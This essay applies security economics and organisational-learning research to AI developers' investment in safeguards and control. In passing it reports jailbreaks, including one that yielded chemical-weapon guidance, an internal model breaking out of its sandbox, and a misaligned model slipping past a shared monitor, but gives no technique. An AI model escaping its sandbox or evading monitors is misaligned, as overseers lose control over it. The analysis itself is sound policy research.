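Who pays for a failure affects both the size of a company's security budget and how well the company spends it. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Ross Anderson (2001) compared fraud at cash machines in several countries. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but suffered much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. A large safeguards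 budget is therefore weak evidence that an AI developer is well protected.

A firm's security also depends on what other firms do. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2003) asked whether firms have enough reason to protect themselves against a risk that others can pass on to them. When the firms are identical, there are often two stable outcomes, one in which every firm invests and one in which none does.

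An invented example shows why. Two firms could each lose $20 million, and each can suffer the loss only once. An unprotected firm has a 20% chance of causing its own loss and a 30% chance of causing the other firm's. Protection costs $3 million and prevents only the failures of the firm that buys it. If the other firm is protected, buying protection saves an average of 0.2 × $20 million, or $4 million, which is more than it costs. If the other firm is unprotected, it may cause the loss anyway, so buying protection saves an average of only 0.2 × 0.7 × $20 million, or $2.8 million, which is less than it costs. With five other unprotected firms, the saving falls to about $0.7 million. AI companies would be in this position if one company's accident led governments to restrict all of them.

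In *The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Moore (2006) use the defence of a medieval city to illustrate how security can depend on different people's efforts. The city's safety depends on the laziest family if each family guards a stretch of the wall, but on the best knight if single combat decides the war. Misuse of AI resembles the wall, because an attacker can choose the least protected model. Research on control is closer to single combat, because one company can help all the others by publishing a good method. The others then have a reason to wait for that company to do the research. Companies may therefore have the least reason to pay for the tools and methods that are easiest to share.

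Buyers add to the problem when they can't tell a secure product from an insecure one. Anderson borrows economist George Akerlof's example of a town with 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Buyers can't tell them apart, so at first they offer the average, $2,000, but no owner of a good car will sell at that price. Buyers soon notice that only bad cars are for sale, and the price drops to $1,000. In the same way, software buyers won't pay extra for security they can't check. Anderson and Moore add that the vendor often doesn't know how secure its software is either. This is at least as true of language models.

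With AI, customers also see a safeguard's drawbacks more easily than its benefits. They notice when it blocks a harmless request, but not when it stops a criminal from finding a jailbreak.

Independent evaluation is the usual remedy, but it can fail for similar reasons. Under an early American scheme, the government evaluated the products it planned to rely on. A later European scheme had vendors pay for the evaluation, so they could shop around for the most lenient evaluator. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputes under its successor and did not find the approach satisfactory in any of them. AI developers that choose and pay their own testers could also shop around for lenient ones.

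Security takes time as well as money. Anderson considers it rational to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" in markets where the early leader keeps its customers. Externalities can thus lead to too little security even when no one makes a mistake. In *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), the US government's Council of Economic Advisers likewise warned of "rational underinvestment".

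### The Gordon–Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a firm should spend if it cares only about its own average costs. Let v be the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra. L is the loss from a successful attack, multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks. The firm spends z dollars, and a measures how quickly spending reduces the risk. In the simplest version of the model, the chance of a breach after spending z is

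v/(az + 1).

Each further dollar reduces the risk, but by less than the one before. The firm's expected gain is the loss it avoids minus the money it spends:

[v − v/(az + 1)]L − z.

It should keep spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss, which happens when

vLa/(az + 1)² = 1.

Solving for z gives the best level of spending:

z* = (√(vLa) − 1)/a.

If vLa is 1 or less, the firm should spend nothing.

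In an illustrative example, v = 0.5 and a = 0.000001 per dollar, so the first million dollars spent halves the risk. If a breach would cost the firm $20 million, then vLa = 10, and the firm should spend about $2.2 million. If the same breach would cost society $200 million, then vLa = 100, and the best amount is $9 million. By stopping at $2.2 million, the firm saves $6.8 million, but society's expected loss is $31.6 million instead of $10 million.

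Gordon and Loeb's model covers a single period, so it leaves out anything that security work contributes later. It is easy to add. Suppose each dollar spent also produces a future benefit of b dollars, in tools and skills that help control later models. The last dollar then needs to save only 1 − b dollars of expected loss, and the best spending becomes

z* = (√(vLa/(1 − b)) − 1)/a.

With a benefit of 50 cents per dollar, the firm's figure rises to about $3.5 million.

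| Loss counted | Future benefit per dollar | Best spending | Chance of a breach afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's own, $20 million | none | $2.2 million | 16% |
| Firm's own, $20 million | 50 cents | $3.5 million | 11% |
| Society's, $200 million | none | $9.0 million | 5% |
| Society's, $200 million | 50 cents | $13.1 million | 4% |

In this example, a company that ignored the harm to others would invest far less than $9 million in security, even if it were convinced that the work would help control future models. If it also expected most of the future benefit to go to others, its investment would stay close to $2.2 million.

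Gordon and Loeb proved that, for the two families of formulas they studied, a firm should never spend more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss it would expect without extra spending. In the version above, the maximum is 25%, and the firm in the example spends about 22%. This limit can't justify a small safeguards budget if the calculation counts only the company's own loss. The limit also no longer holds once security work has future benefits. A future benefit of 60 cents per dollar spent would raise the firm's best spending to $4 million, or 40% of its expected loss.

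In the other family of formulas, very vulnerable systems are extremely expensive to protect. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, spending is worthwhile only if the initial chance of a breach is between about 10% and 70%. A developer who thinks jailbreaks are almost impossible to stop might therefore rationally spend little on stopping them, however much harm they do. Its weak defences would then keep failing, which could reinforce that belief.

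Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses because they didn't think a firm facing one would decide based on average outcomes alone. People who worry about future AI are most concerned about these losses. The model also gives no simple way to estimate v or L.

The assumption that spending can rise in small steps may be the more important simplification for capacity, because a permanent team with its own tools is expensive to set up. The firm in the example gains about $4.7 million by spending $2.2 million, so it would spend nothing if it first had to pay $5 million to create such a team. Society would gain about $81 million from spending $9 million, so the same set-up cost would hardly matter.

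### Choosing how much AI to use

A firm can also limit its losses by using a risky system less. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that chooses both how widely to deploy AI, x, and how much to spend on securing it, d. The AI's capability is θ, the firm's readiness to benefit from it is μ, and λ measures how severe a breach would be. A breach has probability x/(x + d) and costs λxθ. Profit is therefore

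(θ + μ)x − x²/2 − [x/(x + d)]λxθ − d.

Choi assumes that firms give more capable systems more access and authority before they have the controls to limit it, so damage rises with capability. Surveys suggest that this is common. In one from 2026, 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than the agents needed. But firms can change this, and where controls are good, damage rises less with capability or not at all.

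When λθ is greater than 1, the best security spending for any given deployment is

d = x(√(λθ) − 1),

which has the same square-root form as Gordon and Loeb's result. The best deployment is then

x = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ).

If λ is greater than 1, the firm at first uses less AI as the AI improves, because the security burden grows faster than the productivity gain. Choi calls this the deployment paradox. In an illustration based on healthcare, where breaches are expensive, the best level of deployment falls from 1.50 to 1.00 as capability rises from 0.5 to 2, then rises to 1.68 when capability reaches 5.

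If outsiders bear part of the loss, the firm deploys at least as much AI as would be best for society. In Choi's illustration for financial services, outsiders lose as much as the firm does. The firm deploys 1.84 units of AI, while a regulator who could limit deployment but not set security spending would allow 0.26.

By the same formulas, a regulator who controlled both deployment and security spending would make the financial firm spend about twice as much on security per unit of AI. But the firm would deploy only 0.53 units, so its total security spending would fall from 1.07 to 0.65. A slower rollout would therefore sometimes benefit society more than a larger safeguards budget, though it would also give the firm less practice.

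Choi's model covers companies that use AI, and its numbers are illustrative, scaled from average breach costs by industry. It doesn't directly estimate what a jailbreak would cost a company like OpenAI. But a developer whose agents write code and run experiments on its own computers also uses AI, and has to make the same choice about how much authority to give its agents.

### What AI developers do

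Few outsiders can see how much AI developers spend on safeguards, but some have assessed their practices. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, has graded leading developers since 2024 with help from a panel of outside experts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report the risk assessment grades from its Summer 2026 Safety Index. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each received a C+, which means "uneven validity or elicitation" and "little external input". (Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can really do.) Meta received a D+ and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, a D−.

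These grades fit the view that developers underinvest, but they don't establish it, since nobody knows what grade a company would earn if it spent the socially best amount. They also vary more than the theory would predict. All five companies can leave others to bear much of the harm from misuse, yet some assess their risks considerably better than others, so a company's leaders can make a difference despite these externalities.

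Anthropic doubled its cyber safeguards staff only in the month before the Fable 5 launch. If the additional people stayed for just that month, they added about 8% to what the original team could do in a year, and Gleave thinks safeguards need roughly a year. The late effort may still have been valuable, because the team could then test something close to the finished model.

Spending in response to an incident can be substantial but still come too late for the system that prompted it. Anthropic promised more resources after the US government's order forced the model offline: a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, staff to work alongside government testers, and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. OpenAI added its session monitor only after an internal model had broken out of its sandbox. The monitor is a real investment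 because it uses computing power that OpenAI could otherwise give to customers or experiments.

Anthropic's decisions about the launch also show time pressure. According to its *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*, the company started with a very broad biology classifier because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. For another set of safeguards, it decided not to show users when one had been triggered. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. In a statement that Willison (2026) quoted two days after the launch, Anthropic called the decision to hide this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

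This resembles Anderson's account of shipping first and improving later, except that Anthropic's first safeguards for biology and hacking were too strict. It set its cyber classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless, with a wider margin than in any previous launch. Customers noticed the inconvenience but could not see the protection, so a company guided only by what buyers can observe would have blocked less. Anthropic presumably judged that it could not responsibly sell so capable a model otherwise, or that a visible disaster would hurt it more than frustrating customers would.

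#### When liability discourages records

Anderson and Moore note that the law should place liability on the party best able to manage a risk. For AI misuse, that will often be the developer. But liability can discourage a developer from learning about its own failures. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that fear of lawsuits may deter companies from documenting risks, because the record "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". A company could then prefer not to acknowledge a jailbreak report.

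In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it had produced step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon. xAI sent only an automated reply. Liability may not have been the reason, since an understaffed or disorganised team would also have left the email unanswered. Ignoring the email also doesn't remove the record of it, and a court might think worse of an unanswered warning than of a documented investigation.

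Whether developers invest enough depends heavily on the liability rule. A company that is liable only when it has been careless may gain from knowing less, because what it knew becomes evidence. Ignorance does not reduce what it owes if it has to pay for the harm regardless of what it knew. The second rule would be better for capacity, because a safeguards team needs records of past failures to build on.

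Developers care about liability. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to the most advanced AI. Anthropic lobbied against the bill from the start, and OpenAI retreated from its support after a public backlash. A limit like this lowers the company's own loss but not society's. In the Gordon–Loeb example, reducing the firm's loss from $20 million to $10 million would cut its optimal security spending from $2.2 million to $1.2 million.

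### Reputation, customers and regulation

AI companies nevertheless have commercial reasons to invest. The Redwood researcher argued that serious misuse would threaten their success. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes leading technology companies that treat heavy security spending as a given. Foreign governments often attack these companies, and a breach can affect millions or billions of users. Some even look for flaws in other companies' software. Murphy and Stone add that even these companies ignore some of the harm a successful attack does to society. Most other firms spend little on security until someone attacks them. In Britain, for example, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

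The level of investment matters partly because a small increase may achieve very little. Murphy and Stone cite research which found that further investment by both attackers and defenders tends to help the attacker when both invest little, but tends to help the defender once both invest heavily, since the defender can eventually find nearly every flaw in a fixed system.

Anderson illustrates how far away that point can be with a program that has a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours will find about one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours will find about 10,000, or 1% of the total, and so has roughly a 1% chance of having found the attacker's bug. (Anderson's paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, but its assumptions imply the lower figures.) The defender can do much better by removing a whole class of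 bugs at once, or by making the critical part of the system small enough to check thoroughly. A developer that spends heavily on individual patches may therefore remain exposed.

The suspension of Fable 5 supports the commercial argument in one respect. The government forced Anthropic to withdraw its new model for nearly three weeks, so a risk to the public also became a loss for the company. Anthropic then opened a programme through which anyone could report cyber jailbreaks of the model, while its programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons remained much more restricted. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that the strength of outside pressure explains this difference better than the severity of the risk does. The timing of the cyber programme supports their interpretation, though there may be good safety reasons for more secrecy about weapons. Such pressure raises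 spending mainly on the danger that caused the last crisis.

Reputation is a less dependable incentive, because a company can protect it by preventing failures or by playing them down. Developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, which gives them a reason to rate a successful jailbreak as minor. Publicity makes failures harder to play down. Anderson and Moore cite a study in which public disclosure led software companies to fix flaws more quickly, although the number of attacks also rose.

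Large customers could insist on better security, but they have trouble checking it. The Bank of Canada paper *Cyber Risk and Security Investment* models firms that can try to signal their security to clients who can't observe it, and finds that they still invest too little. Customers' interests are also narrower than the public's. A bank that buys access to a model wants to protect its own data, but has less reason to pay for stopping a stranger from getting the model's help with a weapon.

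Regulation can address these gaps more directly. In the Bank of Canada model, a regulator can correct the underinvestment by requiring a minimum level of security or by making firms bear more of their clients' losses. Anthropic has called for strong regulation that applies equally to all leading developers. Kunreuther and Heal's result suggests one reason a developer might want this, which is that a company may be willing to pay for protection if it knows its rivals must pay too. To build capacity for control, a minimum standard would have to cover internal models as well as products. Without such a standard, developers may well invest enough to keep their products on sale but too little in capacity whose benefits arrive years later or go to competitors.

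### Does security work displace work on misalignment?

Securing products could take people and computing power away from research on misaligned models. If each dollar spent on security brings 50 cents of future benefit but displaces research that would have brought 80 cents, the net future effect is a loss of 30 cents. In the Gordon–Loeb example, a firm that counted both effects would spend about $1.8 million on security, compared with $2.2 million if it ignored future effects.

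Displacement is most likely when a company is in a hurry. It can hardly recruit and train many specialists within a month, so it has to take them from other work, as Anthropic did before the Fable 5 launch. Anthropic did not name the teams that lost people or say how long the transfers would last, so outsiders can't tell whether research on control suffered. With a year's notice, a company could hire more people, and the field could train them. Growing a safeguards team steadily would displace less other work than a sudden transfer, and the team would be more likely to keep its members.

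Security work might also help pay for research on misalignment. Good safeguards let a company release a model it would otherwise hold back, and the revenue can fund any kind of research. But the company does not have to spend the money on control, and competition may push it to spend it on more capable models instead.

Safer products can also increase the total risk if they encourage wider use. In Choi's healthcare illustration, λ is 2 and the firm's expected loss from breaches is 2.0. If better containment reduced λ to 1.25, each breach would do less damage for a given amount of AI. But the firm would nearly double its deployment, and by Choi's formulas its expected loss would rise to about 2.9. The firm would still be better off because it would gain more from using the AI. Outsiders who shared the losses would be worse off unless they also shared enough of the gains.

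The conflict is smallest when the same investment protects both products and internal models. Gordon and Loeb left out investments that protect several things with related risks, but their formula can illustrate the effect. Suppose a firm has two systems like the one in the example, each with $20 million at stake. Securing them separately would cost about $4.3 million in total and leave each with a 16% chance of a breach. If a single monitoring system worked equally well for both, the firm should spend about $3.5 million on it, and each system's chance of a breach would fall to 11%. But an attacker or a misaligned model that found a way past the shared monitor could defeat both systems' defences.

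## Do organisations learn from handling flaws, and does the learning last?

Repairing many flaws should make a developer's product safer. It may also make the developer's staff better at finding and preventing flaws, which matters more for controlling future models because the developer will soon replace the product. Researchers have looked for both effects in software, hospitals, airlines and space programmes. They have found fairly clear evidence that old software can become safer as people repair it, but weaker evidence that organisations get better at avoiding new failures.

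### Does finding flaws use them up?

Much security work depends on the belief that new flaws become harder to find as a program ages, because it has a limited number and people keep fixing them. The security engineer Eric Rescorla tested this in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004). After discarding unusable records, he had 1,391 flaws in widely used programs from a US government database. In four major operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0, he found no clear decline in discoveries over time. When he grouped the flaws by the year they entered the software, only those from 1999 showed a convincing decline.

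Rescorla also analysed all the flaws together, which he thought exaggerated any decline. Even then, the supply of flaws took years to fall by half. (His paper gives 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another, while its fitted curve implies 2.8.) On that curve, the chance that somebody finds a particular flaw within t months is

1 − e^(−t/48.6),

or about 22% in a year.

A low chance of rediscovery weakens the case for publishing flaws, since publication also informs attackers. Let p be the chance that an attacker would otherwise find the flaw. C₁ is the damage from attacks while the flaw is still secret, and C₂ is the damage from attacks after publication. Publishing reduces the expected damage only if

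p(C₁ + C₂) > C₂.

If secret attacks would do a quarter as much damage as public ones, p has to exceed 80%. Rescorla suggested moving some effort from finding flaws to installing patches faster and recovering from attacks, but he thought research into new classes of flaw might well be worthwhile.

Others disputed his premise that two people rarely find the same flaw. Ozment (2005) argued against it using records from the operating system OpenBSD. *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that nobody reported for three years, until two teams found it within days of each other. Naked Security, a security company's news site, reported that the share of flaws in Google's Chrome browser found by more than one person rose from 2% in 2009 to 19.1% in 2016. The rise may reflect more people looking for flaws, or better records.

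Ariel Waissbein, who worked at Core Security, raised a different objection in an email exchange with Rescorla. He thought the benefit came when the security community learned from its mistakes and built a theory around them. Counting the remaining flaws would not measure that benefit.

Ozment and Schechter repeated the test with better data in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They chose OpenBSD because its developers had long made security a priority, and they read its source code to work out when each flaw had first appeared. Of the 140 flaws found between May 1998 and November 2005, 87 were already in the code at the start. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. But it took at least 2.6 years to find half of them, and Ozment and Schechter estimated with a statistical model that about a third were still undiscovered at the end.

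A fall in reports could also mean that fewer people were looking for flaws, and Ozment and Schechter had no way to measure how much effort went into the search. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) found in *Software Security Economics* that the number of security fixes rose and fell with the number of people making them, based on the records of Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and of the web server Tomcat. Extra people may have found more flaws, or they may have joined because there were more flaws to fix.

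#### Safer code without better programmers

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD records to 2020, for a total of 263 flaws, and added 1,630 Firefox flaws from 2011 to 2020. Flaws per line of code fell over time in both, but in newly written code the rate fluctuated without a steady decline. They concluded that the software had become safer, although today's developers did not necessarily write safer code.

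Buffer overflows, errors in which a program writes past the memory set aside for it, typically lasted 1,073 days if they entered OpenBSD before 2011 and 603 days if they entered later. Part of this difference is built into the data, because in 2020 a flaw from after 2011 could be no more than about nine years old. The comparison therefore does not by itself show that people had learned to find flaws faster.

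Shi and colleagues credit Firefox's bug bounty with the discovery of many flaws after release. They suggest it explains why Firefox started with far more flaws per line than OpenBSD had at the same age, but then improved faster. In each program's first nine years, flaws lasted an average of 549 days in Firefox and 1,227 in OpenBSD. But Firefox has many more users, and more people have reason to attack it, so the bounty's own effect is unclear. A company could also pay for hundreds of reports and learn little from them if its staff repaired each flaw without asking how it arose.

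Much of OpenBSD's improvement came from people repairing the same code for years. When Ozment and Schechter's study ended, 61% of the lines of code had not changed since it began. A language model that its developer replaces within months has no such stable core, and retraining can bring back old weaknesses or create new ones. The ordinary software around the model, such as its sandbox, permission system and logs, can last much longer. Years of repairs could make those parts safer even if each new model were as easy to jailbreak as the last.

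Rescorla's argument about publication is also weaker for models that run on the developer's own computers. He noted that his calculation would change if a company could repair a flaw without revealing it. An AI developer can often do this by updating a classifier for every customer at once, but it can't do so for a model that people have already downloaded.

### What airlines and space programmes learn from accidents

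Accident records offer a more direct test of learning, because they follow the same organisations for years. American Airlines had 24.8 accidents per million departures in 1957–60 and 3.8 in 1981–86. Better aircraft and regulation may account for much of that fall. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, tried to isolate what airlines learned from their own failures. They studied 310 US airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and serious incidents between 1983 and 1997, and sorted the causes into 23 categories. They then measured how varied each airline's recent causes had been, using the index

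H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. An airline whose last four accidents all had the same cause scores 0. If each had a different cause, it scores ln 4, or 1.39.

Airlines whose accidents had more varied causes went on to have fewer accidents. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes across accidents was associated with 1.66 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of about 4.1. Airlines learned less from repeated failures of the same type, which did not reduce later failures of that type except among accidents with a single cause.

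One executive told the researchers about two accidents at his airline. In the first, a pilot decided to take off without de-icing the plane. In the second, within a year, mechanics repaired an engine problem but forgot to replace some covers, and both engines lost oil in flight. Because the accidents looked so different, the airline investigated further instead of just blaming the people involved, and found that pressure to depart on time had affected both the pilot's decision and the mechanics' work.

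An AI developer could learn in a similar way by investigating biology jailbreaks, hijacked agents and sandbox escapes together. It might find a common cause, such as rushed launches, that a team investigating only one would miss. But the airlines that benefited from variety were mainly those that flew few types of aircraft. Airlines with mixed fleets learned more from other airlines' experience and from general advances in technology. A developer with dozens of products might likewise struggle to understand its own varied failures.

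*Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) compared how organisations that launch rockets into orbit learn from failure and from success. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, the data covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than those that had not. After a year, they had kept 89% of what they had learned from failures but only 34% of what they had learned from successes.

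Organisations learned little from near misses. In 2002 the space shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of foam insulation during launch but completed its mission, and NASA barely investigated. The same fault destroyed Columbia in 2003 and killed seven astronauts. Investigators then conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. Near misses matter especially for AI control, because a developer would want to learn from a contained escape before an uncontained one happened.

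#### A statistical problem

Researchers often measure this kind of learning by predicting each outcome from the number of earlier successes and failures, but this method is seriously flawed. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* applies it to random data, in which nobody could have learned anything, and the method still produces strong evidence of learning from failure.

This happens because, among attempts with the same number of earlier failures, any failure comes last, when the count of successes is highest. The calculation therefore makes successes appear to raise the risk and, to compensate, makes past failures appear to lower it. The running totals also make standard tests of statistical significance unreliable.

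The critique cites both the airline study and the rocket study as examples of similar methods, but doesn't claim to refute either. It applies most directly to Madsen and Desai's comparison of successes and failures. It applies less to Haunschild and Sullivan's main finding, because that finding is about the variety of accidents. But airlines with more accidents also tended to have more varied ones (correlation 0.82), so the effects of number and variety are hard to separate completely.

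The critique argues that it is better to test whether a recent failure changes the next few outcomes. In 111,719 US liver transplants, there was no sign of learning by this measure. After a patient died within a day of surgery, the next patient at the same centre was 0.7 percentage points more likely to die within a day, from a normal risk of about 1%. Transplant centres may still learn too slowly for this test to detect, since it covers at most the next ten operations.

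Interviews support this. Executives usually told the management researcher Amy Edmondson that 2 to 5% of failures in their organisations really deserved blame, but that 70 to 90% were treated as if they did. Employees who expect blame have good reason to hide failures. An AI company could have excellent investigators and still learn little if its researchers did not report what their models had done.

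### Spending before and after a breach

Most of the AI safeguards described so far improved after something had gone wrong. Kwon and Johnson, in *Proactive versus reactive security investments in the healthcare sector*, asked whether organisations do better by investing earlier. They followed 2,386 US hospitals for five years and used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how different features affect the time until a breach. In its usual form,

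h(t) = h₀(t)e^(βx),

where h(t) is the risk of a breach at time t for a hospital that has not yet had one, h₀(t) is the background risk, x is a feature such as early investment, and β measures its effect. A negative β means that the feature goes with a lower risk.

Hospitals that invested in security before a breach had fewer security failures, and got more protection for their money, than those that invested in response to one. In *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*, Johnson (2013) urged healthcare organisations to "stop chasing the past". The study doesn't prove that the timing caused the difference, because a well-managed hospital might both invest early and avoid breaches for other reasons.

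Early investment helped hospitals less when regulation prompted it than when it was voluntary. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), who also studied US hospitals, offer a possible explanation. Some organisations adopt security practices mainly for appearance, and this affects how much they benefit. A hospital can buy the required software without changing how anyone works. AI developers could likewise respond to regulation by publishing an incident-investigation procedure that nobody has the time or authority to follow. Minimum standards might still be worthwhile, since a developer that would otherwise do nothing can gain something even from reluctant investment.

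Investing in security only after incidents may also make managers less aware of danger. *Proactive vs. reactive investment in information security management* simulates a company that does this. The company is slow to build a team that can respond to incidents, and its managers can get stuck in a cycle of failing to see the risks. For example, a company with few monitors may detect few incidents and conclude that it needs no more monitors. This is only a simulation, but it suggests that a developer that barely looks for incidents should not be reassured by a low number of reports.

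### Knowing enough to learn

What an organisation learns from a failure depends partly on what it already knows. In their 1990 paper "Absorptive Capacity", Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal defined the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and use it. They argued that doing research improves a firm's ability to understand other people's results, as well as producing results of its own. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may later be unable to judge which new ideas matter, and may not realise what it is missing.

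One of the better arguments that securing current products helps with later control is that it prepares developers to evaluate new methods. Suppose an outside group publishes a method for detecting when a model is hiding its intentions. A developer whose engineers have spent years building monitors could test it quickly, because they would already have transcripts, test environments and experience with false alarms. A developer without such a team might need months to decide whether the method worked.

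However, absorptive capacity depends on related knowledge, and it is not obvious how closely securing today's models is related to controlling future ones. Experience with monitors should help a team understand a new monitor, but it may help much less with a method that examines the model's internal workings. Cohen and Levinthal also stressed that knowledge has to move within a firm. If the safeguards team never talks to the people who train models, its expertise won't help them notice a warning sign in a training run.

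Experience can also hold an organisation back. In *Organizational Learning* (1988), Barbara Levitt and James March described the *competency trap*, in which an organisation gets good results with an inferior method, keeps using it, and so never gains enough experience with a better one to make switching worthwhile.

Imagine a safeguards team that has become very good at patching classifiers and stops 80% of new attacks. A redesign that restricts what agents can do would stop only 60% at first, because the team is new to it, but that figure would rise by five percentage points a month, matching patching after four months and levelling off at 95% after seven. A manager who compared the two methods every month on current results would never switch, because the redesign would start out worse.

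Companies that launch often are especially prone to the trap, because a new method has to show results before the next deadline. The trap could also explain why a company might keep getting better at repairing jailbreaks while neglecting the isolation and restricted privileges that FAR.AI considered more promising. A developer can avoid it by giving a separate group time to practise the new method before anyone compares it with the old one, though this costs money and produces nothing useful at first.

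### How quickly organisations forget

An organisation can also lose what it has learned. People leave, documents go out of date and nobody remembers why a rule exists. A simple learning curve with forgetting describes this process:

K(t) = λK(t − 1) + new experience.

K(t) is the stock of knowledge in month t, and λ is the share that survives from one month to the next. Small differences in λ have a large effect within a year. If a team stops practising, it has 54% of its knowledge left after 12 months when λ is 0.95 (0.95¹²), but only 28% when λ is 0.90.

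The formula also implies a limit on how much experience a team can accumulate. A team that gains one unit every month approaches a stock of 1/(1 − λ), which is 20 units when λ is 0.95 and 10 when it is 0.90. If a team with a λ of 0.95 has reached 20 and then stops practising for a year, its stock falls to about 11, and it needs roughly three and a half years of normal practice to get back to 19.

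Nobody has measured λ for an AI safeguards team. Madsen and Desai's estimates for rocket launches correspond to a monthly λ of about 0.99 for lessons from failure and 0.91 for lessons from success, though the statistical critique gives reason to doubt their precision. Haunschild and Sullivan tried several ways of discounting airlines' past accidents. The best fit gave full weight to accidents from the previous year, two-thirds to those from the year before and one-third to those from the year before that. Adding older accidents made the fit worse.

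These figures make temporary staffing look wasteful. If the people Anthropic moved to cyber safeguards before the Fable 5 launch went back to their old teams afterwards, they would have started forgetting what they had learned almost immediately. But they might have kept some useful habits, which could help if they returned to research on misaligned models. Written records and automated tests can slow the loss. A test based on an old failure keeps running after its author has left, but someone still has to understand it well enough to notice when it no longer tests anything important.

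### Microsoft after 2002

In January 2002, after several damaging attacks on Microsoft's software, Bill Gates told employees to put security before new features when the two conflicted. The company halted work on Windows for about two months while its programmers took security training and reviewed their code. By 2004 it had turned these practices into the Security Development Lifecycle, a compulsory process for most of its products. Teams had to consider likely attacks while designing a product, check their code with automated tools and pass a security review before release.

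Few companies have made a larger or more public effort than Microsoft to learn from security failures. It had trained staff, written procedures and support from its most senior executive, and these should make learning last.

In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's online email service. They used a stolen signing key from 2016, a digital credential that let them into both consumer and business accounts. They took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. According to Global Relay's *CSRB says Microsoft security culture ‘inadequate’ after US government systems breached*, the State Department detected the intrusion on 15 June and notified Microsoft.

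The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government body that investigated major security incidents, reported in April 2024 that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" (quoted in Schneier, 2024, *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*). The board blamed a series of avoidable errors and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Urgent Communications' *Microsoft Exchange state-linked hack entirely preventable, cyber review board finds* adds that the board thought the company had given too little priority to security investment and careful risk management. The board recalled Gates's 2002 message and concluded that Microsoft had drifted away from it.

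Microsoft had been replacing its old consumer signing keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no automatic system to take over, so the 2016 key still worked in 2023. Microsoft had learned from a failure, but it had learned to protect the service's reliability at the expense of its security. Unlike an outage, which customers notice immediately, an old key causes no trouble until someone steals it.

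Microsoft may have forgotten what it learned. Twenty-one years passed between Gates's message and the intrusion, and many of the people who had experienced the crisis of 2002 must have left. Another possible explanation is commercial pressure, which leads companies to underinvest in security generally. The original lessons may also have been too narrow. The Security Development Lifecycle was mainly a way of writing safer software, while the 2023 intrusion exploited weaknesses in how Microsoft ran an online service, including its management of keys and its monitoring. Microsoft could therefore have been vulnerable even if it had retained everything it learned about secure programming.

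The board's criticism doesn't show that the earlier programme failed, because Microsoft's software might have been much less secure without it, and nobody can test that. One company's history also isn't enough to establish which explanation is right. But if the lessons were too narrow, AI developers could have the same problem. Their safeguards teams mainly protect products and may learn little about monitoring the company's own systems, which was OpenAI's weakness in July 2026.

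### When models change within months

Airlines fly the same types of aircraft for decades, but AI developers replace their models so often that lessons can become outdated before anyone forgets them. The learning curve can include this loss. Suppose a developer releases three models a year, and 80% of what its team knows still applies after each release. With a monthly λ of 0.95 and no new practice, only about 28% of the team's knowledge would still be useful after a year, compared with 54% if the model had stayed the same. With steady practice, useful knowledge would level off at around 10 months' worth of experience instead of 20.

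Developers can influence that 80%. A list of prompts that defeated one model may be almost useless for the next. Knowing that attackers hide requests in unusual encodings stays useful for longer, and knowing how to investigate an unexplained failure may stay useful even longer. Anthropic rebuilt its safeguards after government testers used such an encoding, which probably taught its engineers more that will remain useful than blocking that one encoding would have.

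AI developers get far more practice at handling flaws than airlines and rocket makers do. Users and testers attack deployed models constantly, so a safeguards team can try a fix and see the results within days. But misaligned behaviour in internal models is rarer and harder to recognise. A developer may therefore learn quickly about misuse but slowly about the failures that matter most for control, unless it runs realistic exercises or investigates near misses as thoroughly as disasters.

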